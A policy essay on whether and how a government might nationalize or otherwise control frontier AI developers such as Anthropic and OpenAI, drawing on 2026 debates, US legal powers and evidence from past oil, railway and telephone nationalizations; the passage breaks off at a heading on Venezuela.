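# What past nationalizations predict about public control of frontier AI

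## What public control of an AI developer could mean

Nationalization transfers a private enterprise, or control over it, to the state. A government can do this by seizing the enterprise, buying it or passing a law. Mexico took over the foreign oil companies on its territory in 1938, and Britain bought out its railway shareholders in 1948. Nationalization is usually called expropriation when the government acts by decree and then disputes, delays or refuses payment, as Mexico did at first.

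For some years, the idea of bringing an AI company under public control circulated mainly among safety researchers and writers of policy scenarios. In 2026 it became an ordinary political argument in the United States. It concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, come up most often. Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI are also frontier developers.

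The word "nationalization" combines three questions that can have separate answers: who owns the enterprise and so takes its gains and losses, who operates it (hiring, budgeting and doing the work), and who decides what it may release, to whom and for what use. In most private companies the same few people hold all three powers, but governments routinely separate them. An American drug company owns and runs its laboratories but cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The United States government owns Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, and pays a contractor to run it.

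*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, draws a similar distinction for AI. It focuses on who has custody of the most capable systems, who authorizes their release, who controls access to them, and who has the last word on their use. On this view, formally seizing a company is the far end of a long scale, and a government can go most of the way without buying any shares.

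Public control is the broader term for everything on that scale. It covers any arrangement in which a government owns, operates or makes decisions for an enterprise. The main forms are listed below.

| Form | Owner | Operator | Who decides on release and use | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing or approval | Private | The company | The company, once a regulator approves | New drugs in the United States |
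| Compelled contracts | Private | The company | The government sets which orders come first | Mask and ventilator orders during Covid-19 |
| Minority stake | Mostly private | The company | The company, with the government as one shareholder | Intel, the chipmaker |
| Golden share (a small special stake with veto rights) | Private | The company | The company, unless the government vetoes | U.S. Steel |
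| State-owned enterprise (the government holds a controlling share) | Mostly government | The enterprise's own managers | Managers, under a board the government controls | Saudi Aramco, the oil company |
| Contractor-operated | Government | A private company or university under contract | The government | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Full state operation | Government | The government | The government | The US Postal Service |

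The size of a government's stake in a company is a poor guide to its power over that company. A golden share has almost no economic value, yet the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The FDA owns no part of any drug company, but it can keep a company's product off the market.

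### What a government would be taking over

An oil field stays in place even if its engineers leave, but several of a frontier AI developer's five main parts would not.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the easiest asset to seize. They are files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable machines. But Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders estimate in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026) that a newer model displaces a frontier model within months.

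Developers also need computing capacity, the very large stock of specialized chips on which they train and run their models. They rent much of it from cloud companies, so a government that took over a developer would get the rental contracts, but the cloud companies would still own the chips. The government could keep paying the rent or use its powers over the cloud companies as well. Cloud companies also have influence of their own. According to public reporting cited by The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business alerted US officials to a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and the government then directed a temporary restriction on access to it.

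Staff can resign and take the company's unwritten know-how with them. Schneier and Sanders openly accept this. They would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let the dissatisfied leave. Customers can also switch to Chinese models that have downloadable weights and trail the leading American models by only a few months.

After a takeover, the Treasury would also have to keep supplying the developer's capital, because private investors would have little reason to do so. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. That is roughly two fifths of the whole research and development portfolio that Congress oversees, which Schneier and Sanders put at about $200 billion.

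A government could seize an AI developer's current models and take over its contracts, but it could not seize the company's ability to keep running and improve its technology as fast as its rivals do. That ability depends on people choosing to work there and others choosing to provide money.

### Why the question came up in 2026

Early in the year, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed military use of Claude, which raised the question of whether a supplier may refuse its own government. Anthropic also withheld its Mythos model from the general public because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it only to selected companies and organizations. An essay in The Cairo Review argues that this decision conceded the central premise of state control. If some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch, it is fair to ask why the company alone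 should judge which ones.

By June, President Trump had said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wanted the public to own half of each large AI company. A draft bill from Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn referred to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

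Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, and Sanders argued in August that the government should take full public ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets reject them. They argue that the founders set up both companies out of fear of what unrestrained corporate development would lead to, and that market incentives then captured these companies too. They would split each company in two. A public body like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, would do the research and build the products, and something like a water or power utility would run the computing. Under their plan, models would be open to inspection and answerable to voters, and cooperation would replace rival firms' duplicate training runs. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories.

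The picture of a government rescuing a failing AI company does not fit the end of 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. The argument about accountability still holds, since it does not depend on the share price. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) also argues for public ownership, but on the grounds that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and oligarchs should not hold one. The rescue case and Ackerman's are hard to combine. The first assumes that investors no longer want the companies, so a government could buy them cheaply and their staff would have fewer places to go, while Ackerman's assumes companies at the height of their power, when every part of a takeover would be more expensive.

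Writing for the R Street Institute in June, Adam Thierer argued against state ownership of AI developers. Markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try and fail, he argued, but under state ownership officials would pick the winners and companies would compete for political favor. He also expected American firms to lose the dynamism that put them ahead of foreign rivals. Because people use AI to find and produce information, he warned, a government with some control over it could influence what they read and write. As evidence, he cited the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war.

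Some of this evidence is about regulation rather than ownership. Thierer relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1970s. Kahn concluded that only abolishing the board would help consumers, because it had come to protect the private airlines whose fares and routes it set. His example is at least as strong an argument against licensing AI as against nationalizing it.

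The two sides disagree less about the power over speech that public control would bring than about who would hold it. Schneier and Sanders expect democratic oversight to make the models serve the public. Thierer expects political capture, in which officeholders use the enterprise for their own ends. Neither essay describes a mechanism that would secure the first outcome and prevent the second, which a design for public control would need.

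### Control that stops short of ownership

Both sides also use the phrase "soft nationalization", but with different meanings. The R Street Institute uses it for government stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships", as opposed to outright ownership. An article in The Cairo Review uses it for the gradual build-up of government authority over companies that stay private, which it argues is already happening in the United States.

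In that account, government control grows in stages. The government first gains visibility through reports on large training runs, model evaluations and disclosure of computing clusters. It then makes permission conditional, giving officials a say over risky releases and over who may use a model. Next, developers become tied to government operations as they build classified versions, depend on defense contracts and get priority access to chips and power. Seizure becomes a serious option only if all this fails or a crisis hits. In mid-2026 the country was somewhere near the beginning of this sequence. An executive order in June rejected licensing but set up a voluntary channel through which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Executives reportedly came to treat that access as expected of them, and a voluntary scheme that developers treat as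 compulsory is already well on the way to being a review process.

The author names four things that could push Washington further: a model that plainly crosses a dangerous threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough. Seizing a developer outright would be difficult for practical and legal reasons. Frontier developers are tied to cloud contracts, chip purchases and energy deals, and their employees can easily change jobs. A takeover would also raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly.

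On the same account, China steers its AI companies without owning them. The state has less need for ownership because it has far more ways to make a private firm comply. It registers models, hands out computing capacity, buys services, sets standards, pairs private developers with state-owned enterprises and issues instructions through party channels. Ownership could also do damage, since a laboratory that lost its best researchers or answered mainly to bureaucrats might fall behind despite privileged access to state computing. Beijing would consider harder measures if an indispensable company resisted guidance, or in a war over Taiwan, but would probably start with tighter licensing and direct orders.

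This is one analyst's reading, and it relies heavily on policy documents about talent, pay and support for private firms. Such documents are decent evidence of what Beijing wants in ordinary times but weaker evidence of what it would do in an emergency.

### Legal routes in the United States

A US government that wanted control could use powers it already has, take or buy the company, or ask Congress for a new law.

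*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, ranks the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, as likely the most useful existing power. The Act lets the president demand information from companies, make them fill government orders ahead of others, allocate materials and facilities, and subsidize production. President Biden used the information power in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs, the security of their model weights, and their safety test results. During the Covid-19 pandemic, federal agencies used the priority power to get masks and ventilators on the government's timetable.

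Those orders required companies to increase production. According to the memorandum, using the Act to restrict a developer, for instance by allocating chips only to companies that meet a licensing standard, would be unprecedented. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. None of these powers transfers ownership. The 2019 renewal ran to September 2025, and any later use depends on Congress extending the powers.

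Export controls cover software and data as well as physical goods, and showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists these controls among the tools the government could use to license the spread of AI models. Licensing would give the government a say over release while the company kept ownership and operation. But the rules generally exempt software that has already been published, so they would apply largely to closed models.

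The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property, such as an AI developer, if it pays "just compensation". Porcaro (2026) works through what that might cost in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* If a company has 100 million shares at $2 each, taking all of them costs $200 million. Taking 51 percent costs $102 million and still lets the government hire and fire the board. At Anthropic's first-day value, 51 percent would cost roughly $890 billion.

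A government could control Anthropic by taking only its two special shares, which have no claim on the company's economic value. One, held by a trust, appoints a majority of the board, and the other, held by a company for the founders, carries 50.1 percent of the votes. Porcaro thinks the compensation might fall far below the market value, but he cautions that shareholders would sue, engineers might leave, and a court might well distrust such a novel move. Taking the shares would not help the company raise capital either. Ordinary shareholders would be locked into a company that the state ran for its own purposes, which could discourage new investors.

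A president who tried any of this alone would risk being blocked in court. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

A new law would be the strongest legal basis for public control, and for a licensing system probably the only one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that courts would want clear authorization from Congress before they let an agency approve or block AI models. It argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model as speech but not the weights, so a well-drafted rule on releasing models should survive a court challenge. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because courts presume that advance bans on speech are unconstitutional.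 In practice, regulation may also lag behind the technology, because agencies write rules far more slowly than developers produce models.

### The position in early December 2026

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) recounts how, on 30 November 2026, leaders of the main developers called within hours of one another for limits on their own work. The most detailed call came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. Amodei calls a halt to development "infeasible and undesirable", but he would let the government block training or release, and would make developers wait 60 to 90 days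 before using a new model to build the next one.

Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 and 60 days is a fair measure of how far Amodei thinks a company can go before its rivals have to do the same.

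OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is less specific. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before each increase. In a short commentary with the same title, the education technologist Stephen Downes read this as an elaborate way of setting no limits at all (Downes, 2026). Altman and Brockman also say competition helps prevent a concentration of power, which is hard to reconcile with a single state owner. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation.

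They invited governments into decisions about release and pace but kept ownership and operation for themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that it would impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones cannot. He had also warned against nationalization, so he objects to government control in either form.

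By 2 December there was no new law. In September the developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and VandeHei and Allen found no real enforcement since. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders want an AI bill. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any such bill has to get past a president who prefers a light touch. A bill to nationalize a developer would face the same veto.

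## How to choose past cases and read their results

Anyone voting on a bill to nationalize an AI developer needs to predict how the company would do under state ownership. Past takeovers can help, but either side can find one that suits its argument. A supporter can cite Norway's oil administration and an opponent can cite Venezuela's state oil company, because both already know how those cases turned out. It is safer to choose cases by a rule fixed in advance, and then to work out what else changed at the same time as the ownership.

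Specialists can read the same evidence in opposite ways. Wolf's *Does Ownership Matter?* (2008) cites a finding that one reviewer counted a 1965 study of refuse collection costs as evidence for state ownership, another as evidence for private ownership, and a third as neutral.

### Governments choose their moment

Governments tend to rescue railways that are losing money and seize oil fields that are highly profitable. Canada, for instance, formed its state railway, Canadian National, around 1920, largely from private lines that had run out of money. In both situations, the years just before the takeover were unusual, and results would have changed afterward under any owner.

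The pattern is clearest in oil. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) studied takeovers worldwide from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Their earlier summary for VoxEU, an economics site, counted 73 nationalizations up to 2002, most of them in the 1970s, when prices were at historic highs.

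The three economists ask why a government would seize an oil company when the oil price jumps, since it could instead tax the company more heavily and preserve its reasons to invest. They answer that no outside court can hold the government to a promise to stop at higher taxes. The government is restrained only by the tax it expects from efficient production in later years and by domestic checks on those in power. If the price climbs high enough, the money available now outweighs the later tax, and the government seizes the oil field even though everyone expects output to suffer. The economists also compared each country with itself over time and found that it was more likely to nationalize when its institutions were weaker.

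This makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Suppose a government seizes a field when oil sells for $100 a barrel, and the price then falls to $50. Revenue halves even if the new managers pump just as much oil at the same cost. Someone who compares only the accounts from before and after the seizure will blame the state for the whole loss. They will also blame nationalization for any damage weak institutions did to every company in the country.

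Railway cases have a similar problem, but the outside factor is competition from trucks rather than the oil price. According to Caves, Christensen and Swanson's *The High Cost of Regulating U.S. Railroads*, the railways' share of the market fell from about 75 percent to about 60 percent in both the United States and Canada between 1946 and the mid-1950s. The American railways were private, while the state owned one of Canada's two large ones. Britain nationalized its railways in 1948, during the same shift to road transport, so an account of the British case that leaves out trucks will blame the state for losses like those private owners suffered elsewhere.

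The apparent results of nationalizing an AI developer would depend a good deal on when the U.S. government bought it. If the government bought a developer cheaply after a market collapse, as Schneier and Sanders propose, the company would probably look healthier a few years later simply because markets tend to recover. If it bought Anthropic at its value on the first day of trading, the company would probably look worse. Neither change would be much evidence of how well the government ran the company.

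The oil model is also less useful for explaining why a government would want to take over an AI developer. In that model, governments take over companies for the money to be made, while the main motive in the American debate is control.

### What the oil companies' figures measure

Wolf assembled the fullest statistical comparison of state and private oil companies. He used the trade newsletter *Petroleum Intelligence Weekly*'s annual rankings of the world's 50 largest oil and gas companies from 1987 to 2006, which gave him 1,001 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year). Of the 87 companies that appear, 23 stayed fully state-owned throughout, 35 stayed private, and 28 moved from state ownership to partly or fully private ownership. Companies that shrink far enough drop out of the ranking, so the worst failures among both state and private companies may be missing.

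He estimated the effect of ownership in two ways. The *pooled* estimate compares different companies with one another:

yᵢₜ = a + b·Sᵢₜ + c·Xᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

Here y is the result of interest, such as output, for company *i* in year *t*. S is the share of the company that the state owns, from 0 to 1. X stands for other things that affect the result, such as company size and the price of oil, and e is the unexplained remainder. b is the average difference in y between a fully state-owned company and a private one that match on everything in X.

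The *within-firm* estimate compares each company with itself at other times:

yᵢₜ = aᵢ + b·Sᵢₜ + c·Xᵢₜ + eᵢₜ

The only change is the subscript *i* on a, which gives each company its own starting level. That level accounts for everything about the company that stays constant, including the quality of its oil fields, so b is estimated only from companies whose ownership changed.

The pooled estimate uses every company, but it may reflect good geology rather than good management. The within-firm estimate removes constant differences in geology, but it uses only the minority of companies that changed hands, all of which moved toward private ownership. Using it to forecast the effects of nationalization assumes that a takeover reverses the effects of a sale. That assumption might be wrong, because a sale can bring in capital and new managers over several years, while a takeover could drive away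 staff in months.

#### A worked example

Wolf's clearest illustration concerns how fast companies pump their oil. In his pooled estimate, a private company with 1 percent more reserves produces about 0.66 percent more oil and gas. State ownership lowers that figure slightly, and so does membership of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. With everything else held equal, output is proportional to

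R^(0.664 − 0.037·S − 0.039·O)

where R is reserves in millions of barrels, S is the state's share and O is 1 for an OPEC member and 0 otherwise. The adjustments look tiny, but they are exponents on a large number. For reserves of 4.4 billion barrels, R is 4,400, and 4,400 to the power of −0.037 is about 0.73. Full state ownership therefore cuts predicted output by 27 percent.

| Company with 4.4 billion barrels of reserves | Predicted output per year | Share of reserves produced |
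|---|---|---|
| Private | 297 million barrels | 6.8% |
| Fully state-owned, outside OPEC | 218 million barrels | 5.0% |
| Fully state-owned, in OPEC | 158 million barrels | 3.6% |

The figures include gas as its oil equivalent and are based on a price of $50 a barrel. The effect of ownership is almost twice as large in the within-firm estimate, which suggests to Wolf that companies change their reserves policy when their owners change.

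Wolf gives good reasons not to read the table as a measure of waste, although Victor (2007), another study of the industry, described some state companies' reserves as "dead oil". A government may leave oil in the ground on purpose, because it expects higher prices or wants to keep some for later generations. OPEC members hold back output to support the price. Private companies have less reason to wait, since they cannot be sure that a host government will let them keep a field. A producer that held back cheap oil in the 1990s did well when prices rose after 2000.

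The reserve figures may also be wrong. Kuwait raised its reported reserves by half in 1985 without a matching discovery, apparently because OPEC had decided to base production quotas on reserves. Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, cut its proven reserves from 60 billion barrels to 22 billion between 1997 and 2002, mainly after independent audits. If a company overstates its reserves, it will seem to be pumping them more slowly than it is. Slow extraction can also result from a shortage of money or skilled staff, and the production rate alone is not enough to tell whether it was deliberate.

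#### When the raw numbers favor the state

On plain averages, fully state-owned oil companies have higher output per employee than private ones, at 42.0 thousand barrels a year against 37.9 thousand. But "output" here is the sum of oil and gas production, refining capacity and sales of oil products, and the mix differs between the two groups. State companies pump more than twice as much crude as they can refine, while private companies pump only about 60 percent of what they can refine. Geology probably matters even more. An average well in the Middle East produced almost 4,000 barrels a day, against 14 for an average American well. State companies outside OPEC, which mostly lack such fields, had only 36 percent of the OPEC companies' output per employee.

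The ranking reversed after Wolf adjusted for assets, business mix and oil prices. A typical state company outside OPEC produced 17 to 32 percent less per employee than a private one, and 7 to 18 percent less from the same assets. It also employed 23 to 71 percent more people for the same assets. The ranges are wide because Wolf ran each comparison with two formulas, and one of them fitted the data poorly.

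The OPEC companies still outperformed private ones on these measures. Wolf had few figures on the OPEC companies' assets, with none for Saudi Arabia, Iraq or the United Arab Emirates, and no direct measure of geology for any company. State companies outside OPEC probably did use more labor, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

#### Goals other than profit

A state company may earn less than a private one because its owner wants something other than profit from it. Governments often make state-owned oil companies sell fuel cheaply at home, hire more people than they need or pay for social projects. In one of Wolf's estimates, state companies earned 8.8 cents of profit per dollar of sales and private ones 10.8 cents. Such duties could explain the difference, but so could taxes, since Wolf calculates that a ten-percentage-point difference in tax rates would be enough to produce it.

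He still suggests a sensible use for the number. For a company of median size, the gap in profits relative to assets is $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion a year. A government can compare that with what it spends on cheap fuel and social projects, and ask whether the public is getting its money's worth.

Likewise, a public AI laboratory that published its research and spent longer on safety tests would earn less than a private rival, and the shortfall would measure what those choices cost. But none of these studies measured safety or how well a company answered to the public. They can help forecast staffing and output, though they are almost no help in predicting whether public control would make AI safer.

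A widely cited set of efficiency scores has a similar problem. Eller, Hartley and Medlock (2007), whose work Wolf summarizes, compared 80 oil companies from 2002 to 2004. Their method finds the companies that get the most revenue from a given number of employees and amount of reserves, then scores the others against them, with 1 as the best possible score. National oil companies averaged 0.27, the whole sample 0.40 and the five largest private companies 0.73. However, selling cheap fuel at home reduces a company's revenue, and saving oil for later leaves more of its reserves idle, so both policies lower its score.

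When Eller and his co-authors accounted for state ownership, fuel subsidies and how much of the supply chain each company covered, all the scores rose, and those of the national oil companies rose most. Wolf cautions that adding any variable raises scores to some extent in this method.

#### What happened when governments sold

*Privatising national oil companies* (Wolf and Pollitt, 2008) covers 28 companies from 20 countries whose governments sold shares to the public between 1977 and 2004. It measures each company over the seven years around its first sale. Profit as a share of sales rose by 3.6 percentage points, output by 40 percent and capital spending by 47 percent, while employment relative to business size fell by 35 percent.

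Most of the improvement came before the sale. Governments may have cleaned up the companies to get a good price, which would mean that a state owner can run a company well when it has a strong enough reason to. Or they may have chosen to sell companies that were already improving, which would be the selection problem again. The sample also leaves out companies that governments sold directly to another firm, and all Russian privatizations. The size of the stake the state kept made little difference to the results, except for employment, and Wolf and Pollitt concluded that selling a minority stake captured much of the gain.

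### Ownership, competition and regulation

A government that sells a company often lets in competitors and sets up a regulator at about the same time. If service then improves, any of the three changes might be the cause. Canada's railways come unusually close to a controlled comparison, because two transcontinental lines competed for the same freight under the same national rules for most of the twentieth century. The state owned Canadian National until 1995, and private shareholders owned Canadian Pacific.

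Caves and Christensen (1980), in *The Relative Efficiency of Public and Private Firms in a Competitive Environment*, found no sign that the state-owned Canadian National did worse than the private Canadian Pacific. They concluded that the benefits of competition had outweighed any tendency toward inefficiency under public ownership. Their figures, as reported in Roy and Cofsky's *An Empirical Investigation for Canadian Class I Railways* (1985), show productivity growing by 3.1 percent a year at Canadian National and 2.7 percent at Canadian Pacific between 1956 and 1975. Productivity here means output per unit of labor, fuel, equipment and other inputs combined. Roy and Cofsky extended the comparison to 1981 with somewhat different methods and data, and got 3.25 and 3.09 percent on their preferred measure. They would not attribute the difference to ownership.

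Canadian National's sale in 1995 also makes it possible to compare the company under public and private ownership. Uguccioni (2016), in *Firm-Level Total Factor Productivity Growth*, found that its productivity grew by 4.4 percent a year between 1986 and 2009, against 3.1 percent at Canadian Pacific. Its lead in growth was as large before the sale as after it. Part of that faster growth was catching up, because Canadian Pacific had the slightly higher level of productivity for most of the period up to about 1990. Two companies are too few to show what public ownership does in general, but they do show that a state company can keep pace with a capable private rival for decades.

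The American railways, which were private, did much worse. Between 1956 and 1974 their productivity grew by 0.5 percent a year, against 3.3 percent for the two Canadian companies together. Caves and colleagues blame American regulation, which tightly controlled what railways could charge, while Canada largely let its railways negotiate their own rates from 1956. They put the extra cost at $6.7 billion in 1974 alone. Their explanation is persuasive because railways in both countries had access to the same technology and dealt with many of the same unions. But it concerns price control, and a rule requiring a company to test its product before release could have quite different effects.

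*An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten 1999) uses a broader sample, covering telephone service in 30 countries in Africa and Latin America from 1984 to 1997. It compares each country with itself over time, as Wolf's within-firm estimate does with each firm, and includes ownership, competition and regulation as separate variables. It measures competition by the number of mobile operators that the old telephone company did not own, and regulation by whether the country had a telephone regulator outside a ministry's direct control.

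The average country in the sample had about 4.5 telephone lines per 100 people. Each additional mobile competitor was associated with roughly 0.2 more lines per 100 people. Privatizing the existing telephone company was associated with 1.45 fewer lines per 100 people where there was no separate regulator, and about 0.2 fewer where there was one.

Wallsten warns against taking the privatization figure at face value. Governments may be more likely to sell a telephone company when its service is bad, in which case poor service causes the sale. He also counted the sale of even a small stake as privatization. Both problems affect the result for competition less, although governments may admit more mobile operators after seeing one succeed.

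Li and Xu (2004), in *The Impact of Privatization and Competition in the Telecommunications Sector*, studied telephone companies worldwide from 1990 to 2001. Full privatization raised output and productivity, but selling shares while the state kept control had no significant effect. They also found that stronger competition raised investment and productivity.

Their result on partial sales conflicts with what Wolf and Pollitt found for oil companies. This may be because oil sells at a world price whoever owns the company, while a state that still controls its telephone company can keep protecting it from rivals. If so, the effect of a government stake in an AI developer would depend on whether the government also protected that developer from competitors.

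This evidence is a problem for Schneier and Sanders's plan, which would change ownership and reduce competition at the same time. The railway and telephone cases suggest that reducing competition could do more harm than changing the owner. A single public developer competing with private ones would be much closer to the Canadian case.

### How close each industry is to AI

No past industry is exactly like frontier AI, so a result should carry over only if whatever caused it is also present in AI. Oil is the most popular comparison. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the "sovereign AI" deals that companies such as Nvidia now sell to governments with the arrangements that American and British oil companies made in the Middle East before nationalization.

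The most useful evidence from the oil cases comes from the years after producing countries took over the industry. These countries still depended on foreign experts, because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines while engineering and research stayed abroad. Contracts in the 1970s gave governments more formal authority, but many lacked the technical ability to check what the companies were doing.

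Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in AI. Nvidia's software for building models is free to obtain, but commercial use requires a license that starts at $4,500 a year per chip, which ties the customer more closely to one supplier.

They also acknowledge that the comparison with oil has limits. Oil companies had to go where the oil was and pay the host government for it, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them and can build it in many places. The American case differs too, because their argument is about countries that buy technology from abroad. An American government taking over an American developer would already have most of the experts within its borders, though it would still have to persuade them to stay.

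Five questions help to sort out which parts of the record apply to AI.

- **How quickly does the technology go out of date?** The best AI models do so within months.
- **How easily can staff leave for a rival?** AI researchers can do so easily.
- **Does income come from a natural asset or from skill?** An AI developer's income comes from skill.
- **How far does the enterprise depend on outside suppliers?** Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which other companies supply.
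- **Can rivals abroad take its place?** Barnett and Scher, who work at a research nonprofit that favors an international halt to dangerous AI development, list keeping a lead over other countries among the main difficulties of a government-run American project.

The table scores each industry from 0 (unlike AI) to 2 (much like AI). The scores are rough judgments about the industries in the periods covered above, and another reader could reasonably change several by a point.

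| Feature of frontier AI | Oil | Railways | Telephones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology dates quickly | 0: a field can produce for decades | 0: track and trains last for decades | 1: mobile networks changed the industry in about ten years |
| Staff can leave for rivals | 2: engineers can work for companies worldwide | 0: few employers, and skills suited to one network | 1: more employers once mobile operators arrive |
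| Income comes from skill | 0: mostly from the oil itself | 1: from running a fixed network well | 1: from a network, often with a legal monopoly |
| Outside suppliers matter | 2: heavy use of foreign equipment and expertise | 1: equipment from outside makers | 1: equipment and know-how often from abroad |
| Rivals abroad | 1: they compete on price but cannot take the field | 0: the main rivals are domestic | 0: service is mostly national |

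Oil scores highest, with 5 out of 10, followed by telephones with 4 and railways with 2, but the totals matter less than the individual rows. Oil is a fair guide to what happens when experts leave or foreign suppliers withdraw, but a poor guide to whether a state-owned AI developer could stay profitable, because many state oil companies depend on their oil reserves for profit. Wolf's 27 percent gap in output should not carry over to AI, since an AI developer has no reserves to save for later.

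The railways have the lowest score but offer the cleanest comparison between a public and a private company. Their evidence on competition can still apply to AI, as long as the public developer has real rivals. Canadian National had a nationwide rival, and both railways were also losing traffic to trucks. The telephone studies are most useful when a government plans to change the owner, the number of competitors and the regulator together.

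The row on income also suggests that the oil cases probably understate how quickly a badly handled takeover would damage an AI company. A state oil company that loses its best engineers can go on selling oil for years while it rebuilds, but an AI developer could not rely on income from its existing models for nearly as long.

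## Keeping the people who can run the enterprise

Oil engineers, like AI researchers, can take their skills to another employer, so a government that nationalizes their company can lose them. Foreign experts left Mexico and Iran within months of nationalization. In Saudi Arabia they stayed for years while Saudis trained to replace them. Venezuela's oil workers accepted nationalization in 1976 and ran a well-regarded state company for a generation, until a later government dismissed most of its senior staff in 2003.

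Much of what these people know is tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of individuals and teams, and a new owner gets it only if the staff stay.

### Mexico and Iran

President Lázaro Cárdenas of Mexico expropriated the foreign oil companies in March 1938, after they refused to pay a wage award that the Supreme Court had upheld. The companies withdrew their foreign managers and engineers and organized a boycott, which made it hard for Mexico to find tankers, equipment and buyers. Mexican workers and engineers kept the fields and refineries going. Output fell from about 47 million barrels in 1937 to about 39 million in 1938. It recovered to about 44 million by 1940 but did not pass its 1937 level until 1946.

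A drop of one sixth is modest for an industry that had just lost its senior specialists. Mexicans already did most of the daily work, and the remaining staff could keep the old wells flowing. The foreign companies had been moving their money to Venezuela since the 1920s, and by 1937 Mexico produced only about a quarter of its 1921 peak. Pemex, the new state company, did little exploration in its first years, which is where it most needed the experts and equipment it had lost.

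Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, the forerunner of BP, in the spring of 1951. The new national company offered to keep the British staff on their existing terms, but nearly all of them refused. Britain withdrew its technicians, and the refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world, stood idle. Iran's oil output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to under 30,000 in 1952.

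The order of events suggests that Iran's oil output collapsed because of lost sales rather than a loss of expertise. The Abadan refinery closed at the end of July 1951, two months before the last British staff left, because Iran could not sell the oil. Britain threatened legal action against buyers, and in 1952 the authorities in British-ruled Aden detained a tanker carrying Iranian oil. Iranian engineers later restarted enough of the refinery to supply the home market. Whether they could have run all of it is unknown, because they never had enough customers to try. After the coup of 1953, a consortium of Western companies came in to operate the industry on Iran's behalf, and output passed its 1950 level by 1957.

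An American government that took over an American AI developer would not face a boycott by its own suppliers, so these two output figures overstate that danger. The British staff's refusal is more relevant. They turned down the same pay for the same work because they objected to the new owner.

### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia bought Aramco, which held its main oil concession, in installments from four American companies, the forerunners of today's ExxonMobil and Chevron. The government took 25 percent in 1973, raised its share to 60 percent in 1974 and completed the purchase in 1980. The American companies continued to run Aramco. Even after the sale, they earned a fee on each barrel and marketed most of the country's oil, which gave them a reason to keep good people there.

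Aramco began training Saudis long before the government bought its first shares in 1973. Ali al-Naimi joined in 1947 as an office boy, studied geology in the United States at the company's expense and became its first Saudi president in 1984. An American remained chief executive until 1988, 15 years after the government's first purchase.

Saudi output rose from about 7.5 million barrels a day in 1973 to nearly 10 million in 1980. The country's giant fields and world demand for oil explain much of that rise. The lack of any visible break in operations during the handover is more telling, as is the fact that Saudi managers could run the fields by the time the Americans left. The American partners stayed partly because they wanted the oil. A comparable offer in AI might let the cloud companies that now sell a developer's models keep selling them.

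### Venezuela's takeover in 1976

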